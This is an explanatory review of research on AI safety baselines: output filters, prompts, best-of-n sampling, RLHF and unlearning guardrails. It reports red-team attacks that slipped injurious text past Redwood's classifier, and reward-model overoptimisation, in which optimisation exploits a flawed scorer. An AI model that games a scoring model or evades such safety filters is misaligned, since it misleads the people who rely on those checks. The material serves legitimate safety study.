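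The small difference between 2.8 and 3.0 comes from how the researchers counted prompts. The simple formula pools all snippets. But a user receives one continuation for each prompt, however many attempts it takes, so every prompt should count equally. Because each prompt in the test set had only one continuation, a violent scene with a low acceptance rate would be less likely than a quiet one to appear among the accepted snippets, and its failures would be undercounted.

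An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 90 of 100 prompts are quiet scenes, for which the filter accepts 90% of proposals, none of them injurious. The other ten are fights, for which it accepts only 10% of proposals, and a tenth of those it accepts are injurious. With one proposal for each prompt, the filter would accept 82 on average, of which 0.1 would be injurious, so the failure rate would appear to be 0.12%. But users would eventually receive continuations of all ten fights, and on average one of those would be injurious, so the true failure rate is 1%, about eight times higher.

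To correct for this, the team gave each accepted snippet a weight of 1/a, where a is the acceptance rate on its prompt. They estimated that rate by generating 100 more continuations. A snippet from one of the quiet scenes in the example would have a weight of 1.1, and one from a fight a weight of 10. The weights of all the accepted snippets add up to roughly the number of prompts.

In Redwood's data, the average accepted snippet had a weight of about 1.4, so the simple formula assumes that two snippets weigh 2.8 together. The two that the classifier missed must have weighed about 3.0 together, which raised the estimate a little, because they came from prompts with slightly lower acceptance rates than average. A single miss on a prompt with an acceptance rate of 1% would have weighed 100 and raised the failure rate to about 0.1%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 7 in 100,000, but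 the researchers warn that the true uncertainty is probably greater, since their sample could easily have contained no failures of this kind.

Differences between prompts also explain why the filter rejected only about a quarter of random snippets but 50% to 60% of proposals when the system was running. A few difficult prompts needed many attempts, and these attempts account for a large share of all proposals. On average, the system needed 2 to 2.5 attempts for each continuation.

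The failure rate is much higher on prompts that invite violence. The next table applies the formula to prompts with different shares of injurious proposals. It uses the same classifier error rates for all of them, although the rates would probably vary in practice.

| Injurious share of proposals | Acceptance rate | Average attempts without a limit | Injurious share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
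| 2.4% | 73% | 1.4 | 0.003% |
| 50% | 37% | 2.7 | 0.11% |
| 90% | 7.5% | 13 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 121 | 9.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 640 | 52% |

In the last row, harmless proposals are so rare that an accepted output is more likely than not to be one of the classifier's mistakes. Limiting the number of attempts helps because the system would usually return nothing before it made such a mistake. Shlegeris noticed the same effect in 2021. He reasoned that if the classifier rejects 99 continuations and then accepts the hundredth, it may be unusually likely to be wrong, and he suggested making the filter stricter as rejections accumulate. He also observed that any method for finding a classifier's mistakes can help prevent them in use, for example by giving the classifier the method's result as an extra input. Researchers who develop such a method can therefore often use it to strengthen their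 baseline.

### When the baseline leaves too little to measure

Redwood built the first classifier as the starting point for three rounds of adversarial training. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier accepted. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets to produce more. In the third, contractors used software that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the examples collected so far.

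The comparison meets several of the conditions for a fair test. The team trained every classifier on 166,210 snippets, removing one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one they added. They also trained 25 versions of each classifier with different settings and kept the best, so the baseline was tuned as much as its competitors. The table shows how the four classifiers performed on ordinary stories.

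| Classifier | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Failures per 100,000 outputs (95% interval) | False positive rate | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With contractors' examples | 3 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| With software-assisted examples added | 2 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) | 24.5% | 49.4% |

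The last classifier has the lowest estimated failure rate, but it missed as many injuries as the baseline. Chance could easily account for the difference between two and three misses, and detecting a real improvement would require a far larger test. It would also require more precise labels. The first two labellers disagreed about 391 of the 100,033 snippets, and a third person decided those cases. A few different decisions could have changed the order of the classifiers. One of the baseline's misses depended on the phrase "past life", which the researchers judged to be technically injurious because it implied that someone had died.

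Researchers call this lack of room for improvement a floor effect when the baseline's error rate is close to zero. It probably isn't the whole explanation, since the classifiers also performed similarly at looser thresholds. Ziegler and colleagues note that the adversarial examples were very different from ordinary snippets, so training on them may have taught the classifier little about ordinary ones.

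Without the baseline, the team could easily have mistakenly credited adversarial training with the whole fall from 2.4% to 0.002%, a factor of about 1,100, although the plain classifier had already achieved a factor of about 800.

DeepMind researchers had found a similar floor a year earlier. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways to reduce toxic language: removing toxic documents from a model's training data, steering its internal activations away from toxic text with a method called PPLM, and filtering its outputs. The filter, which the paper called a baseline, sampled up to four continuations and stopped at the first that its classifier rated safe. If none passed, it returned the least toxic. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, according to a separate automatic classifier.

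| System | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 16 | 44 | 87 |
| Strictest selection of training data | 4 | 17 | 41 |
| PPLM | 5 | 25 | 76 |
| Output filter | 1 | 5 | 31 |
| Output filter and strictest training data | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| All three methods | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The filter outperformed each of the other two methods alone in every column. It was the only one of the three that neither retrained the model nor altered its activations. Selecting the training data required training a new model for about five days on 128 specialised processors.

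With no prompt, the filter left so little toxicity that the other methods could hardly improve on it. Welbl and colleagues questioned whether differences at this level were meaningful, especially since the automatic classifier made mistakes. On toxic prompts, however, the filter failed in 31% of cases, and combining it with the most strictly filtered training data reduced this to 8%. This harder test showed that adding a more expensive method to the filter could help. Welbl and colleagues also found that reducing toxicity made models worse at producing text about marginalised groups and in their dialects, which the toxicity scores did not measure.

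In a harder test, Ziegler and colleagues asked contractors to find injurious snippets that each classifier would accept, and measured how long it took. The average time rose from 13 minutes for the baseline classifier to 26 minutes for the final one when contractors used the software, and from 20 minutes to 44 when they didn't. Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, though it had no measurable effect on ordinary stories.

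At a failure rate of 0.003%, someone reading the baseline system's ordinary outputs would have to check about 33,000 on average to find one failure, while a contractor searching with the software needed 13 minutes. The contractors had an advantage, because they could write the continuation themselves and did not have to make the generator produce it. Even so, a low failure rate on ordinary prompts is little reassurance if users are trying to break the filter. The search took twice as long against the final classifier, but still less than half an hour on average.

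### The September 2022 reassessment

The team soon came to view these results less favourably. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, explained why in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which he posted on the online forum LessWrong under the username dmz (dmz, 2022). He wrote that the team had aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. Failures still appeared in random samples, and adversarial training had neither reduced their rate nor eliminated the most blatant ones. He called the tone of the team's first blog post about the results "too positive" and said they regretted giving a misleading impression.

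After the paper's publication, a colleague found a blatant failure by attacking the classifier with the project's own software. In about 40 minutes, he produced a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he "died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below even the strict threshold. Most of the contractors' examples had been much subtler, such as an indirect hint that someone had cut another person's throat the day before. The team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they worked at the edge of the definition. As a result, the classifier had little training on the most blatant cases.

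The team also found that the classifier had learned little from the adversarial examples in its training data. At a threshold of 50%, where a classifier chooses the more likely label, it labelled more than 99% of the software-assisted snippets in a validation set as harmless, although labellers had marked 79% of the corresponding training examples as injurious. The strict threshold of 0.18% had hidden this problem, because the same classifier missed very few injurious snippets of this kind at that setting. It must therefore have scored most of them above 0.18% but below 50%.

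This makes the doubled search time harder to interpret. dmz suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks, without becoming more reliable elsewhere. Many contractors had found simple tricks and reused them, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the software-assisted examples. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to find new kinds of failure. He also thought the task made it too easy for a model to fail through lack of understanding, so a larger model might have scored better without teaching the team much about alignment.

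The classifiers were small, and the team's own choices could explain the weak results, so he did not conclude that the project had shown adversarial training doesn't work. The team moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check, because they expected to learn faster from them.

In the comments on the post, a reader, Quintin Pope, tried the exploding-eyes example on GPT-3. The model got it wrong when he asked whether the text contained violence or injury, but got it right when he prompted it to work through the text step by step. This suggested that a general model with a good prompt might be a better filter than the specially trained classifier. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that a different model's success on this example was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted the team's classifier. To compare the two fairly, someone would have to attack GPT-3 with the same tools and measure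 how long it took to find a failure.

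## How much do prompting and choosing among samples achieve without further training?

Besides filtering, developers have two simple ways to improve a model's answers without changing its weights. They can put a prompt before the user's question, or they can generate several answers and return the best one. Researchers have compared both methods to alignment training.

### A prompt made of conversations

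Askell and colleagues wrote a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words long, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They tried it on models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. To measure its effect, they wrote about 200 test items on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour. Each item paired a better answer with a worse one, and they checked which one the model favoured.

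The prompt raised the models' scores, and larger models did better with it. Harmlessness improved too, although none of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt, but toxicity appeared to fall with model size when the prompt was used.

The prompt made small models worse at writing Python functions but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. A research group that can only afford small models may therefore conclude that prompting is a weak baseline and overrate its own technique.

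### Training the prompt into the model

The prompt also took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens (words or fragments of words) that these models could read at once. Askell and colleagues avoided this with context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were present. The original model reads passages from a large collection of text with the prompt in front of them, and gives its probabilities for each next token. A copy of the model then reads the same passages without the prompt, and training adjusts its weights until its probabilities match. If p₀ is the original model, p_θ the copy, C the prompt and X a passage, training minimises:

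L(θ) = KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

The loss is zero when the copy predicts exactly what the original would predict with the prompt. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations themselves could easily damage the model's other abilities, because they contain so little text. Context distillation avoids this because the passages are ordinary text. It changes the weights but needs no human judgements beyond the prompt.

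The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many tests, including toxicity. Crowdworkers who talked to both preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation made the models slightly worse. When the researchers added a short prompt after training, context distillation lost much of its advantage over plain fine-tuning on the conversations.

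### Three styled examples against trained models

Askell and colleagues mostly compared prompted models with one another. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared prompted models with models trained with fine-tuning or RLHF. It started with base models, which have only learned to predict text and may respond to a question by repeating it or writing more questions.

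"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" first examined what alignment training changes. The researchers had Llama-2-7B-chat, a model trained with RLHF, answer 1,000 questions. For each token in its answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked that token. The base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the tokens it ranked lower were stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to disclaimers and refusals.

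These percentages make the effect of training look smaller than it is, because the base model always continued text that the trained model had written. Training often made the token "cannot" more likely, for example. That word near the start can turn an answer into a refusal, even if the two models agree on every word after it.

Lin and colleagues then developed URIAL, a prompt of about 670 words for base models. It contains general instructions and three questions with model answers, about renewable energy, interrogating a suspect, and torturing a friend who stole money. The answers are friendly and well organised, often with a numbered list and a closing summary. The last answer declines to help with torture and suggests better ways to deal with the theft.

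GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers to 1,000 instructions on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table gives the average grade on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Base model with a plain template | Base model with URIAL | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

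On Llama-2-7B, URIAL closed 91% of the gap between the plain template and RLHF. On the other two models, it scored higher than the trained version. Style accounts for much of this improvement. Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 with a few plainly written examples in the prompt, and 3.72 with examples chosen for each question from a set of 800,000. Automatic graders may give higher scores for polished formatting alone, although human judges agreed with their comparisons 87.8% of the time.

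Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from three to eight raised Llama-2-7B's safety grade from 4.29 to 4.97, close to the trained model's 5.00, but slightly lowered its other five grades.

### Where the prompt falls short

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models. They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10.

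| Model | URIAL, first answer | Trained, first answer | URIAL, second answer | Trained, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL prompting scored higher than the trained version for only two of the models tested, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, and only on first answers (7.49 against 7.31 for Mistral). Both models were in the original study. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the trained model's first-answer score rose by 1.6 points and the prompted model's by 0.1. The finding that prompting could match RLHF therefore held for the trained models of 2023 but not for later ones.

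The gap between the prompted and trained models is widest on follow-up questions, partly because URIAL's examples all end after one answer. With two-turn examples, Llama-3.1-8B's grade for its second answer rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71. That closes 58% of the gap, so more than half of the weakness came from the choice of examples rather than from prompting itself.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some of URIAL's success came from the settings used to generate text. Lin and colleagues had penalised repetition and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so that the model always chose the most probable word. With these settings, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples. URIAL raised this to 7.00, and the trained version scored 8.06. Crediting the prompt with the whole improvement over a base model at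 ordinary settings would therefore overstate its effect. Unlike the base model, the trained model did about equally well at every setting.

Giving prompting and fine-tuning the same examples makes for a cleaner comparison. Zhao and colleagues did this with between 3 and 4,000 examples. With high-quality examples, the two methods did almost equally well on first answers. On second answers, fine-tuning was clearly better, and prompting did worse than the base model alone. The benefit of adding examples to the prompt levelled off after 10 to 30. A developer with a few good examples may therefore do almost as well by prompting as by fine-tuning, but one with thousands has a good reason to fine-tune.

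Adding carefully chosen examples can make the prompt work better. With three more examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on first answers in MT-Bench, not far below the trained model's 8.27. However, the researchers chose those examples by searching for ones that raised the MT-Bench score, so the result probably overstates how well the prompt would do on new questions.

### Choosing the best of n answers

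In best-of-n sampling, one model answers the same question n times, another scores every answer, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Unlike a filter with a threshold, best-of-n always returns an answer and always takes the same number of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, notes that developers can add best-of-n to almost any model, including one already trained with RLHF.

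Best-of-n requires no further training of the generator, but it needs a scoring model, usually the same kind of preference model that RLHF uses. This makes it a particularly useful baseline for RLHF, because comparing the two can isolate the benefit of the reinforcement learning step.

To see how far best-of-n moves the generator's distribution, rank all possible answers by score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is how many times more likely best-of-n makes an answer at position u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-n returns. The average of log u over those answers is −1/n, so:

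KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The formula is exact if no two answers tie. A real generator can produce the same answer twice, which makes the true figure lower, so *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the formula as an upper bound, crediting Beirami and colleagues and Mroueh.

The answer that the scoring model rates highest out of 16 outscores another random answer 16 times in 17, or 94% of the time. A threshold filter that accepts only the top 11.8% of answers has the same win rate. It would need 8.5 attempts on average instead of 16, but it changes the distribution more than best-of-16 does, with a KL divergence of 2.14 nats according to the formulas in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). It also requires the developer to know in advance what score marks the top 11.8%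 for each question.

### Selection against RLHF

A scoring model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, and choosing the highest-scoring answer also selects for the model's errors. If it scores long answers slightly too high, for example, the top-scoring answer of 1,000 may simply be very long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a large scoring model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller scoring models on its outputs, then used these to improve a language model by best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

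With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the researchers pushed harder for a high score from the smaller model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the initial gain and β how quickly the smaller model's mistakes outweigh it, and both values depend on the method. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples, and drawing more would make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000 samples.

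Reinforcement learning moved the model much further, as measured by KL divergence, for the same improvement. But training can change a model in ways that add to the divergence without affecting either score, so a larger divergence does not make reinforcement learning the worse method. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare different kinds of optimisation. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Redwood's use of KL, because Redwood compared only filters.

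When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the smaller model, the results were much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first gave a lower gold score than best-of-n but eventually reached a higher peak, so RLHF did add something beyond selection in this experiment. Because the gold model was a substitute for human judges, the experiment cannot show whether people would have noticed the difference.

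In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used newer models to study how much selection can achieve with a given amount of human feedback. They trained scoring models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, made by a model with 70 billion weights in place of human judges. They then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The best improvement they could achieve grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. By this rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the possible gain by only about 40%.

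They also showed that if the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method with a KL divergence of K from the original model can raise average quality by more than σ√(2K). Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, which gives a limit of 1.92 standard deviations. With a perfect scoring model it gains 1.77, so no form of training with the same KL divergence could do much better. This fits a theoretical result cited in *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) that, under some assumptions, best-of-n approaches the best possible result of reinforcement learning with limited KL divergence.

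Aouad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced best-of-n with an idealised version of reinforcement learning. But they simulated it by reweighting the same 8,192 answers instead of training a model, so their results cannot show whether real training would produce better answers than those in the sample.

### When selection becomes too expensive

The gains from best-of-n shrink quickly as n grows. The next table assumes normally distributed scores.

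| Answers generated | KL divergence in nats | Average score of the best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 4.86 |

Sampling 16 answers and keeping the best gives more than a third of the gain from sampling a million. Getting an answer at least three standard deviations above the mean takes about 740 samples on average, compared with about 32,000 for four standard deviations and 3.5 million for five.

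Suppose each answer costs $0.002 to generate and score, and a training run costs $100,000. Choosing the best of 16 samples adds three cents to every answer, so training that gave the same improvement would be cheaper after 3.3 million answers. Finding an answer five standard deviations above the mean by selection would cost about $7,000. If training could make such answers typical, it would be cheaper than selection by the fifteenth answer.

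Participants in a 2022 online discussion of RLHF debated whether this drawback might be worth accepting for safety. One of them imagined a model with three parts, which produce text that is true and persuasive, only true, or only persuasive. People can rate only how persuasive the result is. Training might give all the control to the purely persuasive part, whereas a filter keeps the existing mixture, in which persuasive answers also tend to be true. But if the purely persuasive part is good at persuading, a filter would need exponentially many samples to match the trained model's ratings, so a developer who wanted high ratings would choose training.

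Others doubted that filtering is safer than reinforcement learning. One replied that reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence should not generally exploit a flawed score more than best-of-n does. Another suspected that filtering only seems safer because nobody filters enough samples to match a trained model's ratings. The results of Gao and colleagues somewhat support these doubts, since best-of-n also made answers worse when n was large enough, and the two methods looked similar at equal scores.

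Developers can avoid generating many samples for each answer by training a model to imitate the answers that best-of-n would select. *The Best of N Worlds* lists several methods for doing this. As with context distillation, training reproduces the simple system's behaviour with less computation per answer. A developer can therefore use best-of-n first to find out whether the improvement is worth having, and train a model only if it is.

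Scores are not always normally distributed, and on some tasks an answer is either right or wrong. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 16 attempts will include a correct solution 81% of the time, though the scoring model still has to identify it. More attempts will not help if the model never solves the problem.

### Can a base model give a trained model's answers?

Choosing among samples can find only answers that the model already produces, so its usefulness depends on whether alignment training adds new behaviour or makes existing behaviour more common. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) studied this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, testing versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with about 7 billion parameters on 434 questions about controversial topics and 50 other open-ended questions.

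Trained models are known to give less varied answers than base models. Lake and colleagues first examined what training removes and found that most of the missing content was unhelpful. They also found that a single answer from the trained model often combined useful points scattered across several answers from the base model. On controversial questions, the base model's answers usually supported either yes or no, while the trained model's more often presented both sides.

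They then tried to make the base model reproduce the answers of the trained model, Llama 2 Chat, through prompting alone. They measured similarity by the share of distinct words, reduced to their stems, that two answers had in common. When Llama 2 Chat answered the same open-ended question repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity of 0.34 to each other. With the best prompt, the base model's answers had a similarity of 0.33 to Llama 2 Chat's, which by this measure is about as similar as Llama 2 Chat's answers were to each other. On controversial questions, the similarity was 0.36 among Llama 2 Chat's own answers and 0.31 between the two models' answers.

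However, the best prompt included a summary of the trained model's answer to the same question. A developer would need the trained model to write such a prompt, so this method could not replace training in a product. The researchers also took five samples from the base model and looked for the one closest to the trained model's answer. Their experiment shows that the base model can produce similar answers, but not that it would do so reliably for an ordinary user.

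Lake and colleagues conclude that current alignment training captures useful behaviour of the base model without extending it. Lin and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from comparing tokens. If they are right, prompting and selection are natural alternatives to training, because all three favour good answers the model can already give. The evidence is fairly strong for single answers to everyday questions, but it comes from small models or models released before 2025.

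The results on follow-up questions and generation settings support a more demanding view, that training is valuable mainly because it makes models reliable. The two views are compatible, since a model may be able to behave well long before it does so consistently. Consistency matters most in long tasks. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time, while one that succeeds 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. Grading a single answer would barely distinguish the two models.

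Lin and colleagues warn that training may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks. Their prompted base models were weak at coding and mathematics. Choosing among samples is also harder with agents. A chatbot can write 16 answers and show the user one, but an agent cannot take back an email it has sent and try again. Developers would have to run the attempts in a simulated environment or choose among proposed actions before the agent acts.

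## Do unlearning and steering methods beat a filter or a prompt?

Prompts, filters and best-of-n leave a model's weights and internal workings alone. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has or shows certain knowledge. Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Both are more specialised than a prompt or a filter, but in several comparisons they have struggled to do better.

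### Training a model to forget

A developer might want a model to forget a person's private details, a copyrighted book or facts that would help someone make a biological weapon. The surest way is to remove the material from the training data and train a new model, but this is expensive for a large model, so most unlearning methods fine-tune the existing one instead.

Gradient ascent, the crudest of these methods, runs training in reverse so that the unwanted text becomes less probable. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich developed a subtler method to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from a small Llama 2 model. They compiled a dictionary of neutral replacements for words specific to the books, and gave a second model extra training on the books. They used both to estimate what a model never trained on the books would write, then fine-tuned the original model on the result. Another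 method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains a model so that hazardous texts produce useless activations while other texts produce nearly the same activations as before.

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuning with guardrails, which are prompts or filters that leave the model's weights unchanged. They used three existing tests and very simple guardrails.

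The first test has 300 questions about Harry Potter, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. The guardrail was a prompt telling the model to answer as if it had never known them. The prompt halved the score of Llama-2-7B, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it more. This was the only comparison of the two methods on the same model. The prompt worked better on larger models, and a prompted GPT-4 showed less familiarity than any of the Llama models, including the fine-tuned ones. But comparisons between different models mix the effect of the method with the effect of the model, as Thaker and colleagues acknowledge.

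The prompt also unexpectedly hurt accuracy on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing, while fine-tuning lowered it only to 55.7%. On two other tests of general ability, the prompt did slightly better than fine-tuning.

### Filtering by name and by topic

The second test, TOFU, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors. Researchers train a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. A prompt had no effect, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the answers. To detect answers about a forgotten author, they tried asking a language model, training a small classifier, and searching for the author's name. The table gives percentages.

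| Filter | Refused, 2 authors to forget | Other questions answered correctly | Refused, 20 authors to forget | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.0 | 99.8 | 92.2 | 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.5 | 75.3 | 92.5 | 21.2 |
| Trained classifier | 97 | 99 | 97 | 93 |
| Name search | 100 | 100 | 92 | 100 |

Llama-2-7B blocked most of the harmless answers when given a long list of names. The name search, which requires no AI, was nearly perfect because almost every question names exactly one author. It would be a poor safeguard in practice, since a user could describe an author without naming them. Its success shows that the test has a weakness, which an unlearning method could also exploit by learning to react to names.

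The third test, WMDP, has multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computer systems. A model that has forgotten the material should get about 25% right by guessing. Each answer is a single letter, too little for an output filter to examine, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions. Llama-2-7B judged whether each question was about biology or computing and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If it would not, the system told the main model to give a random wrong answer. The researchers also tried a prompt that said, "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly."

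The next table shows the percentage of correct answers. Lower is better in the three hazardous subjects, and higher is better in college virology and MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

| System | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | Hazardous chemistry | Virology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 25.9 | 57.1 |
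| Prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 46.1 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 48.2 | 56.6 |

Thaker and colleagues describe guardrails as comparable to fine-tuning, which is only partly true here. In biology, RMU closed 84% of the gap between the unmodified model and guessing, compared with 42% for the filter. But RMU also reduced performance on ordinary virology to guessing, while the filter preserved most of it. RMU had no effect on chemistry, where the filter helped. A developer mainly worried about biological weapons would choose RMU, but one whose users include medical students might prefer the filter.

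### Hidden or removed?

All three tests measure only a model's outputs. A model that retains a fact but never outputs it scores the same as one that doesn't retain it, so the scores can't show whether a method removed the knowledge or hid it. Thaker and colleagues concluded that unlearning research needs measures that distinguish the two, for example by examining the weights.

They also argued that hiding a fact sometimes works as well as removing it. They assumed that users reach the model only through the developer's service and don't try to trick it, so all they see is its answers to straightforward questions. Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove knowledge either. Other researchers got information about Harry Potter out of the model that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned.

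Thaker and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were more likely to invent an answer when they failed to give the real one, whereas guarded models usually refused. A refusal is safer for someone who relies on the facts, but it reveals that the subject is off limits.

### Guardrail baselines in 2026

Two years later, Pan and Wang (2026) used versions of these guardrails as baselines for a new system, *ICCU*. It sorts the material to be forgotten into topics and has a language model write a refusal rule for each. It then measures how close each question is in meaning to those topics. If a question is close enough, a language model reads the relevant rules and decides whether to refuse.

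The simplest baseline, a language model asked whether a question fell within the forbidden subject, did badly. With Qwen3-14B, it refused 47.0% of the hazardous biology questions and 28.4% of the general-knowledge questions in MMLU, compared with 96.0% and 3.3% for ICCU. However, ICCU appears to have derived its rules from the same questions on which Pan and Wang tested it, while the simple filter had only a description of the subject. The difference may therefore be due more to ICCU's access to the questions than to its method.

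A trained classifier was a much stronger baseline. On TOFU with 20 authors to forget, it refused every question about them and none of the others, although Pan and Wang attribute part of this to overfitting. It still refused 92.0% of the questions when they were reworded, but only 49.2% when they were translated into French, 11.5% in Portuguese and 11.3% in Russian. ICCU refused at least 92.5% in every version, because it compares meanings with a model trained on many languages. A classifier built on the same multilingual model might have done equally well, but Pan and Wang do not report one.

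A simpler version of ICCU refuses any question close to a forbidden topic, without consulting the rules. With Llama-3-8B, it refused 98.3% to 99.3% of the hazardous questions in the three subjects and 5.0% of MMLU questions. The full system, which does consult the rules, refused 93.4% to 97.1% of the hazardous questions and 3.1% of MMLU questions. The rules therefore reduced false alarms slightly but let more hazardous questions through.

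ICCU is itself a guardrail, since it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Pan and Wang also compared it with five fine-tuning methods, used to make the model unlearn the three hazardous subjects one after another. On Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 25.5%, about the level of guessing, but it also cut MMLU from 74.7% to 23.9%, so the model lost nearly all its general knowledge too. The best fine-tuning method kept MMLU at 61.9%, and ICCU kept it at 73.1%.

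RMU reduced Llama-3-8B's MMLU score from 60.6% to 26.4%, a much larger loss than the one point Thaker and colleagues reported for a different model in the earlier study. Repeated unlearning may explain the larger loss, since each round can add to the damage, but RMU may also have needed more careful tuning.

### When the weights are public

A developer's prompt or filter offers no protection once a model's weights are public, because anyone can download the model and run it without either. This is the strongest argument for changing what the model knows, but the change must also survive fine-tuning by anyone who has the weights.

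*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead tested keeping the hazardous material out of the training data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that releases open models, worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained the baseline model on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text and the others on the same data after filtering. All other settings were the same, so any difference between the models came from the filter.

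The filter first searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms typical of texts on biological risks. About 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed. A small classifier then reviewed the rest. The two stages added less than 1% to the computation required for training. In some versions, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, with little effect on most tests of general ability.

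The best filtered models scored close to guessing on WMDP's biology questions. The researchers then tried to undo the effect of filtering by training the models on 300 million tokens of biorisk papers, the kind the questions came from. All the models improved, but the filtered ones stayed noticeably below the baseline.

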